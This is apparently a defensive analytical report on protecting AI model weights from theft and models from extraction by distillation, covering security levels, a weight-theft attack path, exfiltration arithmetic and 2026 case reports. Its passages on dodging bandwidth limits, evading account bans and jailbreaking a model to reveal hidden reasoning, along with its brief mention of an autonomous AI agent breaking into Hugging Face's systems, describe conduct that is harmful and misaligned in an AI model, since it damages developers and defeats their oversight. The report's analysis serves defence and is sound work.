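The experts then scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each of the five categories of attacker, OC1 to OC5. The scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with basic security, and that the attacker makes one attempt. An attempt succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. An attacker who tries repeatedly is more likely to succeed. If one operation has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent operations succeeds is about 65%.

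Attackers below OC4 probably cannot use eight of the 38 vectors. The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking, but much less about attacks involving spies, suppliers or physical access. Most agreed that no one could score the AI-specific vectors with confidence. The scores are therefore least reliable for the attackers that pose the greatest threat to a leading developer.

The list is more useful for finding gaps, because strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another. A company can encrypt its central store, patch every server and still lose the weights through a copy that a researcher made for an experiment and forgot about.

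### The five security levels

RAND's security levels correspond to its five categories of attacker, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Who it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks (OC1) | A second login step; regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort (OC2) | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
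| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders (OC3) | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups (OC4) | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted in memory; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; eight independent layers |

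The study first addresses insiders at SL3, although it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. A company at SL2 may pass its outside reviews and still have its weights stolen by a resentful engineer.

The definition of SL5 is also more cautious than those of the lower levels. A system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" the attackers in question, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. According to the study, nobody could yet reach SL5 in 2024. Part of the difficulty is that a commercial model needs some connection to its customers. This makes its weights harder to protect than those of an unreleased model, which a developer can lock in an isolated room.

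The experts mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2. Their views on the upper levels ranged from the belief that SL3 was enough against any attacker to the belief that no system would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted that a developer must cut access to the weights to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. SL4 and SL5 are best read as informed proposals, because no one has tested them against the attackers they are meant to stop.

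### Work on security since 2024

SL5 has attracted the most follow-up work. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people from AI developers, chip suppliers, data centres and national security are writing a technical roadmap and a standard for it. Thiergart (2025), one of the group's leaders, said in a May 2025 talk, *Security*, that the aim was to give American developers the option of SL5 within three years. Even that would require early decisions, because thick walls and specially made hardware take more than a month to add to a data centre.

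*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 study, proposes a national programme with government involvement to reach that level. It warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers who have few resources of their own. RAND has also extended the framework to training methods, with 44 attack vectors and five matching levels. It found that the measures at the lower levels are close to what most leading developers may already do.

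Developers publish less about the security measures they have in place. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls around the weights, including limits on outgoing traffic and a requirement that two people approve access. It said the controls were aimed primarily at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state, which is roughly OC3. The 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels to recommend security for models that reach particular dangerous capabilities. Both companies are describing their own policies, and an outsider can't tell from these descriptions whether a given attack would fail.

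### Mapping a theft

In one plausible theft, the thief learns who runs the storage systems, obtains an administrator's login, finds the weights, copies them to a machine with internet access and sends them out. The table shows the labels an analyst could use.

| Step | ATT&CK | ATLAS | What the labels leave out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research the target | Gather victim identity information | Search open technical databases | Which few people can reach the weights |
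| Log in as an employee | Valid accounts | Valid accounts | Whether the employee is a victim or an accomplice |
| Find the weights | Cloud storage object discovery | Discover AI artefacts | Which copy has the weakest protection |
| Copy them | Data from cloud storage | AI artefact collection | How valuable the file is |
| Send them out | Exfiltration over web service | Exfiltration via cyber means | The size of the file, and so the time needed |
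| Run, retrain or study the copy | None | Full AI model access, then AI attack staging | That the developer can no longer see anything |

ATT&CK covers the break-in well because, up to the third step, it could equally be an attempt to steal other data, such as payroll records. ATLAS also identifies the target as an AI artefact, but that label covers both a small test dataset and the weights of a company's best model. An analyst has to note separately which model was stolen, whether the copy was complete and whether the developer had already released the model.

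Logging in with real credentials is probably the most likely way in. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) found no malware in 82% of the hostile activity that the security company detected, and abuse of valid accounts made up 35% of incidents in cloud systems. Lists of malicious file hashes don't help against someone who logs in with a valid account. The useful indicators are unusual behaviour, such as an account reading a weights file it has never opened before, or someone making a new copy that no training run or product launch explains.

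An insider can skip the first two steps, and perhaps the third. The logs then show an authorised person opening files the job requires, and neither catalogue helps much in distinguishing this from ordinary work. The theft may only become detectable when the insider starts moving the copy somewhere it shouldn't go.

Almost every route an attacker can take through the network ends with sending a very large file out. This makes exfiltration a chokepoint in the attack flow, and a developer can calculate how much it constrains an attacker.

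### How long a terabyte takes

A terabyte is 10¹² bytes, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A connection of 1 gigabit per second carries 10⁹ bits each second, so it transfers a terabyte in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. Slower connections take proportionally longer.

| Speed of the connection | Time to send 1 terabyte |
| --- | --- |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
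| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

Suppose the security team reviews unusual transfers once a day. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief who starts just after one review will finish long before the next. At 10 megabits per second, the thief will have copied only 108 gigabytes by then, about 11% of the file. A model with most of its weights missing doesn't work, though an expert might still learn something about the design from the fragment.

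The limit delays the theft, which helps only if someone is watching for it. A thief can also shorten the delay by storing each weight in half a byte instead of one. This halves the file and cuts the delay from 9.3 days to 4.6, though it makes the model somewhat worse. If the limit applies to each machine separately, a thief who controls ten machines can send a tenth of the file from each at the same time.

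RAND's experts argued heatedly over this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both views are understandable. A service that writes 100,000 answers at once, each at 50 tokens per second and 4 bytes per token, would have to send out 20 megabytes (160 megabits) every second. A limit on the whole service couldn't be lower than that, and a thief who used all of it would have the terabyte in about 14 hours.

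But if 1,000 separate groups of processors share the work, each with its own copy of the weights, each group needs only 160 kilobits per second. Stealing the weights through one group limited to that rate would take about 580 days. The measure seems to work well when the developer can put a small limit close to each copy, and poorly when it can only put a large one at the edge of the network. Pictures and video need far more bandwidth than text, so a service that produces them would need looser limits.

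None of this applies to a thief who copies the file to a portable drive and carries it out. At 200 megabytes per second, copying the whole terabyte takes 83 minutes.

### Leaked weights

In 2024 RAND knew of one leak, or perhaps two, that had put a leading model permanently beyond its developer's control.

Meta's language model LLaMA is a clear case of weights leaking without an intrusion. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, and it sent the files to many people outside the company. About a week later, somebody posted one of those copies for anyone to download. Meta couldn't recall the files, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops.

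In the other case, a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive described it as a compressed version of an older model and confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

A more recent case did involve intruders. Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers, found on 6 October 2026 that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. It told customers the next day that it had detected no unauthorised access to their models or datasets. Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) reports that on 23 October criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines. A day later, they reached its development machines through the provider. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers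 of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) dates the notice about this second breach to 9 November.

Accounts differ on what the intruders reached. Greig mentions datasets and "other AI-related data". 林 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險*, is more specific and includes incomplete model weights. If that is right, this is a rare public case of intruders reaching weights inside a company's systems, though it falls short of the theft of a leading developer's best model. One customer, the software company Notion, used Fireworks partly to run open-weight models. The weights of such models are already public, but those of a version that a customer had retrained privately would not be.

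The intruders may not have wanted the weights. Fireworks linked the breaches to a wave of attacks in which criminals steal access to AI models and resell it. Those resellers need working credentials, so the intruders may have copied part of a model only incidentally. An analyst who recorded the case as "weight theft" would describe the technical event but might well get the intent wrong.

The case also illustrates two of the simplest of the 38 vectors, misused credentials and a supplier with access. An attacker does not need to be a state to use either one.

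### Stolen designs and secrets

Several of the best-known thefts from AI developers involved designs rather than weights. Stolen weights give the thief one finished model immediately, while stolen designs can't be run but may help a well-funded company build its own models for years.

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from employees' discussions. According to the report, the hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but didn't tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer information and they believed the culprit was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

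The case of Linwei Ding, whom Google hired as a software engineer in 2019, went to court. According to the 2024 indictment, Ding copied material from Google's files into a note-taking program on a company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account over about a year. Ding was authorized to access the files, and documents are small, so a limit on outgoing traffic would have made little difference.

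The files covered hardware designs and the software that Google uses to train large models in its data centres. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) describes them as hundreds of confidential documents, taken to build a start-up in China. On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* presented the verdict as exposing a theft for China's benefit.

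On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned half of that verdict, acquitting Ding of all the espionage charges. The judge found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone who did, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The seven theft convictions, which carried up to ten years each, stand (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). The sentence, imposed on 1 September, was one day short of a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

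The ruling shows why analysts should grade claims separately. There was strong evidence that Ding took the files but weak evidence that a state was behind the theft, even though it fitted a familiar story about China. Reports written between January and August 2026 may still call this a proven case of state espionage.

### State-linked groups and AI companies

In June 2026 CrowdStrike (2026) published a report on threats to technology companies under the headline "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build". CrowdStrike found that groups linked to China carried out more than 58% of the state-sponsored targeted intrusions against the sector. One of these groups, which CrowdStrike calls Murky Panda, tried common passwords on many accounts in a campaign that affected more than 340 organisations in the United States.

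The report also covers North Korean operatives who use false identities to get remote jobs at technology companies, which RAND calls "candidate placement". CrowdStrike attributes 47% of state-sponsored "interactive" intrusions to one such group. That share and China's add up to more than 100%, so the two figures must count different things and can't be compared directly.

CrowdStrike's report, which covers April 2025 to March 2026, is good evidence that state-linked groups want technology companies' secrets, but weak evidence that any of these groups has stolen a model. The company's announcement describes no theft of weights. According to Claims Journal's *Chinese Hackers Pose Biggest Espionage Threat to Tech Firms, CrowdStrike Says* (2026), the report names no victims, and its technology sector includes IT consultants and chip makers as well as AI developers. Adam Meyers, who heads CrowdStrike's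 work on adversaries, did describe leading AI developers and smaller specialist ones as targets. China's embassy in Washington rejected the report, and CrowdStrike sells protection against the groups it describes.

Headlines about other campaigns need the same care. *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026) describes a July 2026 phishing campaign in which a Chinese group posed as a former White House official and invited AI experts at universities, think tanks and law firms to join an invented "AI Policy Advisory Committee". Those who replied received a link to a fake login page. These experts may know a good deal about export controls, but few of them have access to model weights.

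Attackers also target the software and services that AI developers share. In August, CrowdStrike (2026) reported that a North Korean group had inserted a malicious package into 131 software frameworks for building AI applications. In July, Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems and reached internal datasets and credentials, according to a statement quoted in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Neither report describes stolen weights, but both kinds of access could be a step towards stealing them.

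### Why the record is so thin

The public record appears to contain no confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a leading developer's model. That could mean it hasn't happened, nobody has found out, or those who know have kept quiet.

Model weights could be stolen without the public learning of it. Copying a file leaves the original in place and working, so the victim may not notice the theft. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Even a victim that discovers a theft may have no legal duty to announce it, since data breach laws mostly protect personal information. OpenAI's executives gave a similar reason for not announcing a breach in 2023.

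The known cases are also a biased sample. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because the leakers posted the models online, whereas a spy agency would keep stolen weights secret.

The absence of publicly known thefts of model weights by states is weak evidence that none has occurred. If states had stolen weights four times, and each theft had a 10% chance of becoming public, the chance that none would have become public is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If each theft had a 50% chance of becoming public, that figure would be about 6%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends almost entirely on how often such thefts become public, which nobody outside the intelligence agencies can estimate with much confidence.

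Weight theft may be rare, so the absence of known cases does not show that thieves are evading detection. Stealing weights takes skill and risks a diplomatic dispute, and the stolen model starts to become outdated immediately. A rival can also learn a lot from an engineer who is willing to talk, or by opening an account and querying the model.

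## Assessing extraction of a model's abilities through its outputs

A rival that opens an account doesn't get the model's weights, but it can distil the model by training its own model on the answers. Distillation also has a legitimate use, as developers routinely distil their own large models into small, cheap ones.

### How one model learns from another

The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. A collector typically goes through five steps:

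1. Assemble prompts that cover the wanted skill, such as a few hundred thousand programming problems.
2. Send them to the teacher and store the answers.
3. Throw out the bad answers, for instance by running the code.
4. Train the student on the rest.
5. Test the student and write more prompts for the areas where it is still weak.

The mathematics belongs to step 4. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each one, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. If the teacher gives token v the probability p(v) and the student gives it q(v), the usual measure of the gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

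D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it is large when the student thinks the teacher's favourite tokens unlikely. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the average divergence, over all the prompts and all the positions in the answers, as small as possible. Here is a toy case with three possible ways to continue "The capital of Australia is":

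| Next word | Teacher | Student before training | Student after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canberra | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Sydney | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Melbourne | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Divergence from the teacher | 0 | 0.37 | 0.01 |

API customers often see only the text, not the probabilities. The collector can then train the student by minimising −ln q(w) for each word w that the teacher wrote, which makes those words more likely. If the teacher wrote "Canberra", the untrained student's loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Averaged over many answers, this loss equals the divergence plus a term that depends only on the teacher, so minimising one also minimises the other. The collector needs more answers without the probabilities, so hiding them makes collection more expensive but does not prevent it. One reply shows that the teacher can say "Canberra", but the collector needs hundreds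 to show that the teacher says "Sydney" 8% of the time.

In ordinary distillation, the student model trains on text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, mistakes included. One remedy is to have the student write the answers and the teacher grade them, then use reinforcement learning to train the student towards answers with high grades. The provider's logs then show long answers in the prompts and short scores in the replies, so a detector that checks only for requests for worked solutions would miss this kind of distillation.

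### Why reasoning is worth more than answers

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. A student model trained only on 17 × 24 = 408 learns one fact, but if it is also trained on the steps 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408, it can start to learn a method. The written reasoning also gives the student many more tokens to match. On a hard problem, these can number in the thousands and include dead ends and checks that the student would otherwise have to discover by trial and error.

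OpenAI shows API customers only a summary of its models' reasoning. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes an experiment OpenAI published in November 2026 on how much this protects against extraction. OpenAI trained two copies of one student model, one on a strong teacher's full reasoning and the other on the summaries and final answers that users see. The copy trained on the full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests.

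The result supports hiding the reasoning, but OpenAI has a commercial reason to hide it anyway. Full reasoning is also longer than a summary, so part of the advantage may come from having more text to learn from. Comparing the two student models doesn't show how close either came to matching the teacher model.

Some collectors target a model's hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an operation that began by the first week of July. Its operators manipulated exchanges with the models to make them reproduce protected reasoning. They didn't break OpenAI's encryption, enter a database or get direct access to stored conversations.

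Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI blamed parts of the distillation campaign on people associated with Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, without offering hard evidence. The "bypass" avoided the encryption without breaking it. Outsiders have a fairly clear account of what happened, but they have to rely on OpenAI's claim about who was responsible.

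### 16 million exchanges

The first public accusations of this kind were against DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model startled investors in January 2025. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had blocked suspicious accounts. A year later, OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American models by concealed methods, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Lawfare noted that in the same month Google described an attack that used about 100,000 queries to its Gemini models.

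The figures of 16 million exchanges and 24,000 fraudulent accounts mentioned earlier come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which attributes the activity to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 150,000.

If the collection lasted three months, the average account, with about 670 exchanges, sent about seven requests a day, fewer than many programmers send in a morning. Some accounts must have sent far more, but a provider that investigated only accounts with thousands of exchanges could have missed most of this traffic. Together, the accounts would have sent nearly 180,000 requests a day, so the analyst has to assess the campaign as a whole.

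The same figures give a rough idea of the price. Suppose each answer was 2,000 tokens long and cost $15 per million tokens. The answers would come to 32 billion tokens and cost $480,000. If each fraudulent account cost $5 to set up, the total would rise by $120,000 to $600,000. That is under 1% of the $78 million that RAND's study of weight security cited for training GPT-4.

If the provider gets better at detection and closes each account after 100 exchanges, the collector needs 160,000 accounts, which cost $800,000, and the total rises to $1.28 million. That is more than double the earlier total but still small for a well-funded company. OpenAI seems to accept this. 新智元 reports that OpenAI bans whole networks of accounts at a time, in some weeks tens of thousands of accounts, and that its stated aim is to leave collectors with less material, gathered more slowly and at a higher cost.

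### The joint advisory of September 2026

The US government's most detailed account is advisory AA26-251A, which the NSA, CISA and the FBI published on 8 September 2026. It names six Chinese companies. The table draws on both the advisory and a summary of it in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Company | When | Some of the US models it used | What it wanted |
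| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT-4 and GPT-5; Grok 4 | Reasoning, legal work and agent functions, for its V3 and R1 models |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | GPT-4o for Kimi K2; Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 | Mathematics, software engineering |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Versions of Claude; GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service, characters and images |
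| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code; versions of Gemini | Reasoning and software engineering, for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Versions of Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 | Coding and agent functions, for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5; Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The companies reached these models through their developers' APIs and through cloud companies that also sell access. They also used aggregators, which offer many providers' models behind one interface and automatically obscure details about the user. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. And they used "transfer stations", grey-market proxies that resell access to models that American companies don't offer in China.

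Transfer stations, or relays, are a large business. Markovic (2026), *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, gives a figure of "over 10,800" in its summary, so the summary and headline presumably count different things. The summary describes distillation only as a possible use of the relays. Many customers may just want a chatbot they can't otherwise get, so traffic from a relay is weak evidence that somebody is training a model.

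An analyst should record some of the conduct in the advisory as unauthorised use, separately from extraction. MiniMax's engineers used Claude Code for their own programming and tried to trick it into believing that it was a MiniMax product. That may well break Anthropic's terms, but it adds nothing to the abilities of MiniMax's models unless someone trains them on the outputs.

### The ATLAS mapping, and four behaviours without an entry

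The agencies used ATLAS to describe the campaigns from preparing resources to exfiltration. The table lists behaviours from the advisory and SecureWorld's account of it, each with the ATLAS technique that seems to fit best.

| Behaviour | Closest ATLAS technique | What the label leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use grey-market proxies | Acquire infrastructure | Who else uses the same proxies |
| Open many accounts with similar registration and payment details | Establish accounts | That one organisation controls them |
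| Send thousands to millions of queries on one topic | AI model inference API access | Anything that separates the collector from a customer |
| Get the model to narrate reasoning that the provider restricts | LLM jailbreak | Whether the narration matches what the model did |
| Redirect traffic to a new model within 24 hours of its release | Acquire infrastructure | The speed, which suggests preparation |
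| Save the answers and train a student on them | Exfiltration via AI inference API: extract AI model | That the training happens where the provider can't see it |

The last row needs the most care because the provider sees only that it is sending answers, as it does for any customer. To infer that those answers were used to train another model, it has to rely on the pattern of requests, other intelligence, or a rival model that later behaves suspiciously like its own.

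MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat intelligence, has republished an earlier set of ATLAS data that describes a replicated model as a resource for staging an attack. The attacker practises on the copy and then attacks the original. A rival developer, however, wants the copy itself as a product. Labelling the twelve accounts from the earlier example as attack staging would lead readers to expect a second attack that nobody plans to carry out.

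The agencies list four behaviours that they say ATLAS doesn't cover:

- Evading subscription and regional limits. StepFun, for example, ran pools of employee accounts and balanced its sessions across them.
- Routing requests centrally. One internal system takes every request, chooses a model and a provider, and gives the company a single point of control.
- Sanitising metadata. Software automatically strips out details that could identify the sender.
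- Optimising costs. The system treats the choice of route as a pricing problem and picks the cheapest one that works.

Attackers and legitimate companies both behave in these ways. Many companies route requests among several AI providers to save money, and removing personal details before sending text to a supplier is good privacy practice. If MITRE adds entries for these behaviours, analysts will have names for them but will still need other evidence of hostility.

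When one provider blocks a group of accounts, the central router sends their work elsewhere. The provider sees requests stop, and a cloud company or a competitor sees similar requests start at about the same time. Neither change means much alone, but repeated matches in timing would be hard to explain innocently.

### What the indicators can show

Most of the advisory's indicators concern how accounts behave rather than the content of their queries. CyberInsider lists the first five in this table, and SecureWorld mentions the sixth.

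| Indicator | Why a collector leaves it | Who else might |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business-scale traffic from a consumer subscription | A flat monthly fee is cheaper than paying per token | A programmer who leaves agents running overnight |
| A new account that reaches its limit at once | The prompts were ready before the account was | A firm switching from another provider |
| Activity around the clock | A program is working through a list | Any automated service |
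| One account at many internet addresses | A team shares it, or proxies carry its traffic | Staff who travel or use a VPN |
| Coordinated behaviour across different access routes | One router controls them all | A company with a backup supplier |
| Frequent switching between models | The collector wants the best abilities of each | A customer comparing products |

Every indicator can arise from innocent use, and hostile accounts are so rare that any one indicator alone would mostly flag honest customers. The first is perhaps the most useful because a provider can remove the advantage of a flat fee by capping usage, without identifying who was exploiting it.

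Analysts can use a product launch to test whether accounts are coordinated. MiniMax's traffic moved to a new Claude model within a day, which the agencies took as a sign that MiniMax was watching Anthropic and had its infrastructure ready. Enthusiasts also try new models on the first day, but they don't usually all switch at the same time. Before a launch, a provider can record which accounts it suspects of belonging together, then see whether they switch in the same hour.

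### Do the dates fit?

According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve models came out after R1.

DeepSeek kept releasing updated versions, so the claim isn't necessarily wrong. The table shows which version each model could have helped to train.

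| Model on DeepSeek's list | Released | Earliest plausible use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | The original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | Update to V3, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 previews | Spring 2025 | Update to R1, 28 May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.2 series, from 29 September 2025 |
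| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | Final V3.2, December 2025 |

Later versions therefore explain much of the list, but not the dates in the advisory. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't exist in mid-2025. The authors may have combined a longer list of models that DeepSeek queried with the dates of an earlier campaign. (The list also has a "GPT-4 Mini" and a "GPT-4 Nano", names that OpenAI never quite used.)

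The dates matter most for the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 is misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* calls this the advisory's sharpest line. The figure dates from December 2024, so any American data behind it must have come from models available by then, which on this list are GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a smaller relative. DeepSeek also said in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run and left out earlier research. The figure did mislead many people, but mainly because they read it as the total cost.

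The list doesn't include OpenAI's o1, the American model that worked most like R1 in 2024. R1 was famous for long chains of reasoning, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o don't reason at such length. The list is fairly good evidence that DeepSeek distilled American models during 2025, but much weaker evidence that it built the original R1 by copying American reasoning.

The other lists have similar flaws. MiniMax supposedly used Gemini 3 Pro to improve M2, but it released M2 in October 2025, before Gemini 3 Pro came out, so the agencies probably mean a later version of M2. Two of the 18 entries on Moonshot's list, "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", are the official name and the nickname of the same model. Another entry is GPT-3, though OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 models more than a year before Moonshot's campaign began.

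A fourth entry, GPT-oss-20b, is an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence. Anyone can download it and generate as much text as they like without an account. Moonshot may have used it, but that wouldn't meaningfully count as unauthorised extraction. Its inclusion suggests that the authors listed every American model they found in Moonshot's work without checking how each one got there.

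These problems lower confidence in the advisory's details, and an analyst who copies the lists into another report will copy the mistakes too. They don't undermine the evidence of large coordinated campaigns, which the providers saw in their own logs.

### Independent evidence, state awareness and replies

The agencies name the three companies that Anthropic accused in February and add three more. This is only partly independent confirmation because, according to SecureWorld, the advisory points to industry disclosures of proxy networks with tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. An analyst who treats the Anthropic and government reports as separate evidence may count the same logs twice.

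Other details in the advisory would be hard to learn from a provider's logs, such as StepFun's pools of employee accounts, how the routing systems weigh prices, and what each company wanted the data for. These details may come from intelligence sources that the agencies can't reveal. If so, they are the most valuable part of the advisory, but outsiders can't check them.

SecureWorld points out that the agencies' hedged claim about the Chinese government's awareness is an inference, and the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as tacitly encouraged but not directed by Beijing. Encouragement is a stronger claim than awareness, since a government can know what its companies are doing without encouraging it.

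SecureWorld, CyberInsider and CyberScoop quote no reply to the advisory from any of the six companies or from Chinese officials. This leaves readers without the other side's explanation of the accounts and the data, though the missing replies aren't an admission. In February, Lv and Zhang reported on Anthropic's accusations in *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations*, for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

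DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge when *Nature* published its paper on R1 in September 2025, telling the reviewers that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. That denial covers only R1 and OpenAI. DeepSeek accepted that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by OpenAI's models. A model can learn to call itself ChatGPT from such pages, because the web is full of text in which ChatGPT introduces itself. This behavior is therefore weak evidence of distillation, though people often cite it as proof.

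### How much of rivals' progress does distillation explain?

The agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show that the companies valued the data. Measuring how much the data helped would require training the same model with and without it, which only the companies could do.

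DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The 32 billion tokens estimated above for all of Anthropic's 16 million exchanges would be about 0.2% of that, so distilled data can't have replaced the bulk of ordinary training. But developers use far smaller datasets to teach a finished base model particular skills. DeepSeek trained a family of smaller models on about 800,000 examples from R1, roughly a twentieth of the number of exchanges Anthropic counted.

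Those smaller models are the best public evidence of what distillation can do. DeepSeek trained a base model with 32 billion weights in two separate ways. The version trained with large-scale reinforcement learning solved 47% of the problems in a hard mathematics contest, while the version trained on R1's worked answers solved nearly 73%. The comparison involved only one base model, and DeepSeek owned the teacher, so it had full access to the teacher's reasoning. The result still shows that a student model can gain a great deal from a modest number of good examples.

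Distillation probably affects how quickly a rival catches up in coding or mathematics more than whether it can build a large model at all. The rival still needs data, processors and engineers for the base model. Dependence on distillation also varies by company. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude could have improved particular skills, but they are unlikely to be the main reason for its success unless it collected much more elsewhere. The description of distillation as "core" fits MiniMax better, given its 13 million exchanges.

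CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, worries about the cumulative effect of distillation. It argues that Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of American models they distil, just as models begin to help with AI research. MiniMax says that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training. If that becomes normal, a developer that briefly catches up through distillation could keep improving its models without further access to the American ones. The argument depends on the distilled model being good enough to do useful research, and training it to copy answers to known problems may not achieve that.

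The operational effect also depends on what the student will refuse. Anthropic warns that illicitly distilled models lack the necessary safeguards, and Just Security argues for government action to keep extracted abilities out of China's military and intelligence systems. The teacher's filters run separately from the model, so a student doesn't automatically inherit them. It may inherit some of the teacher's refusals if they are among the collected answers, though a collector has good reason to discard them. The student's developer can also add safeguards, so an analyst should test the student before assuming it has none.

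### Theft, or a broken contract?

On 23 April 2026, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, in a memorandum known as NSTM-4. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the campaigns let foreign actors release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The word "appear" is apt because a distilled model can do well on the tests its developer prepared for and badly on others.

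This is less clearly theft than the headline suggests. The teacher model still works, nobody has copied its weights, and the collector usually paid for the answers. Using those answers to build a competing model does, however, breach most providers' contracts with their customers. Copyright may not help the provider much, because American law protects only works with a human author. Writers, artists and news organisations are also suing American AI companies for training on copyrighted work, as CyberScoop notes. A developer that defends such training as fair will find it awkward to call training on its own model's outputs theft.

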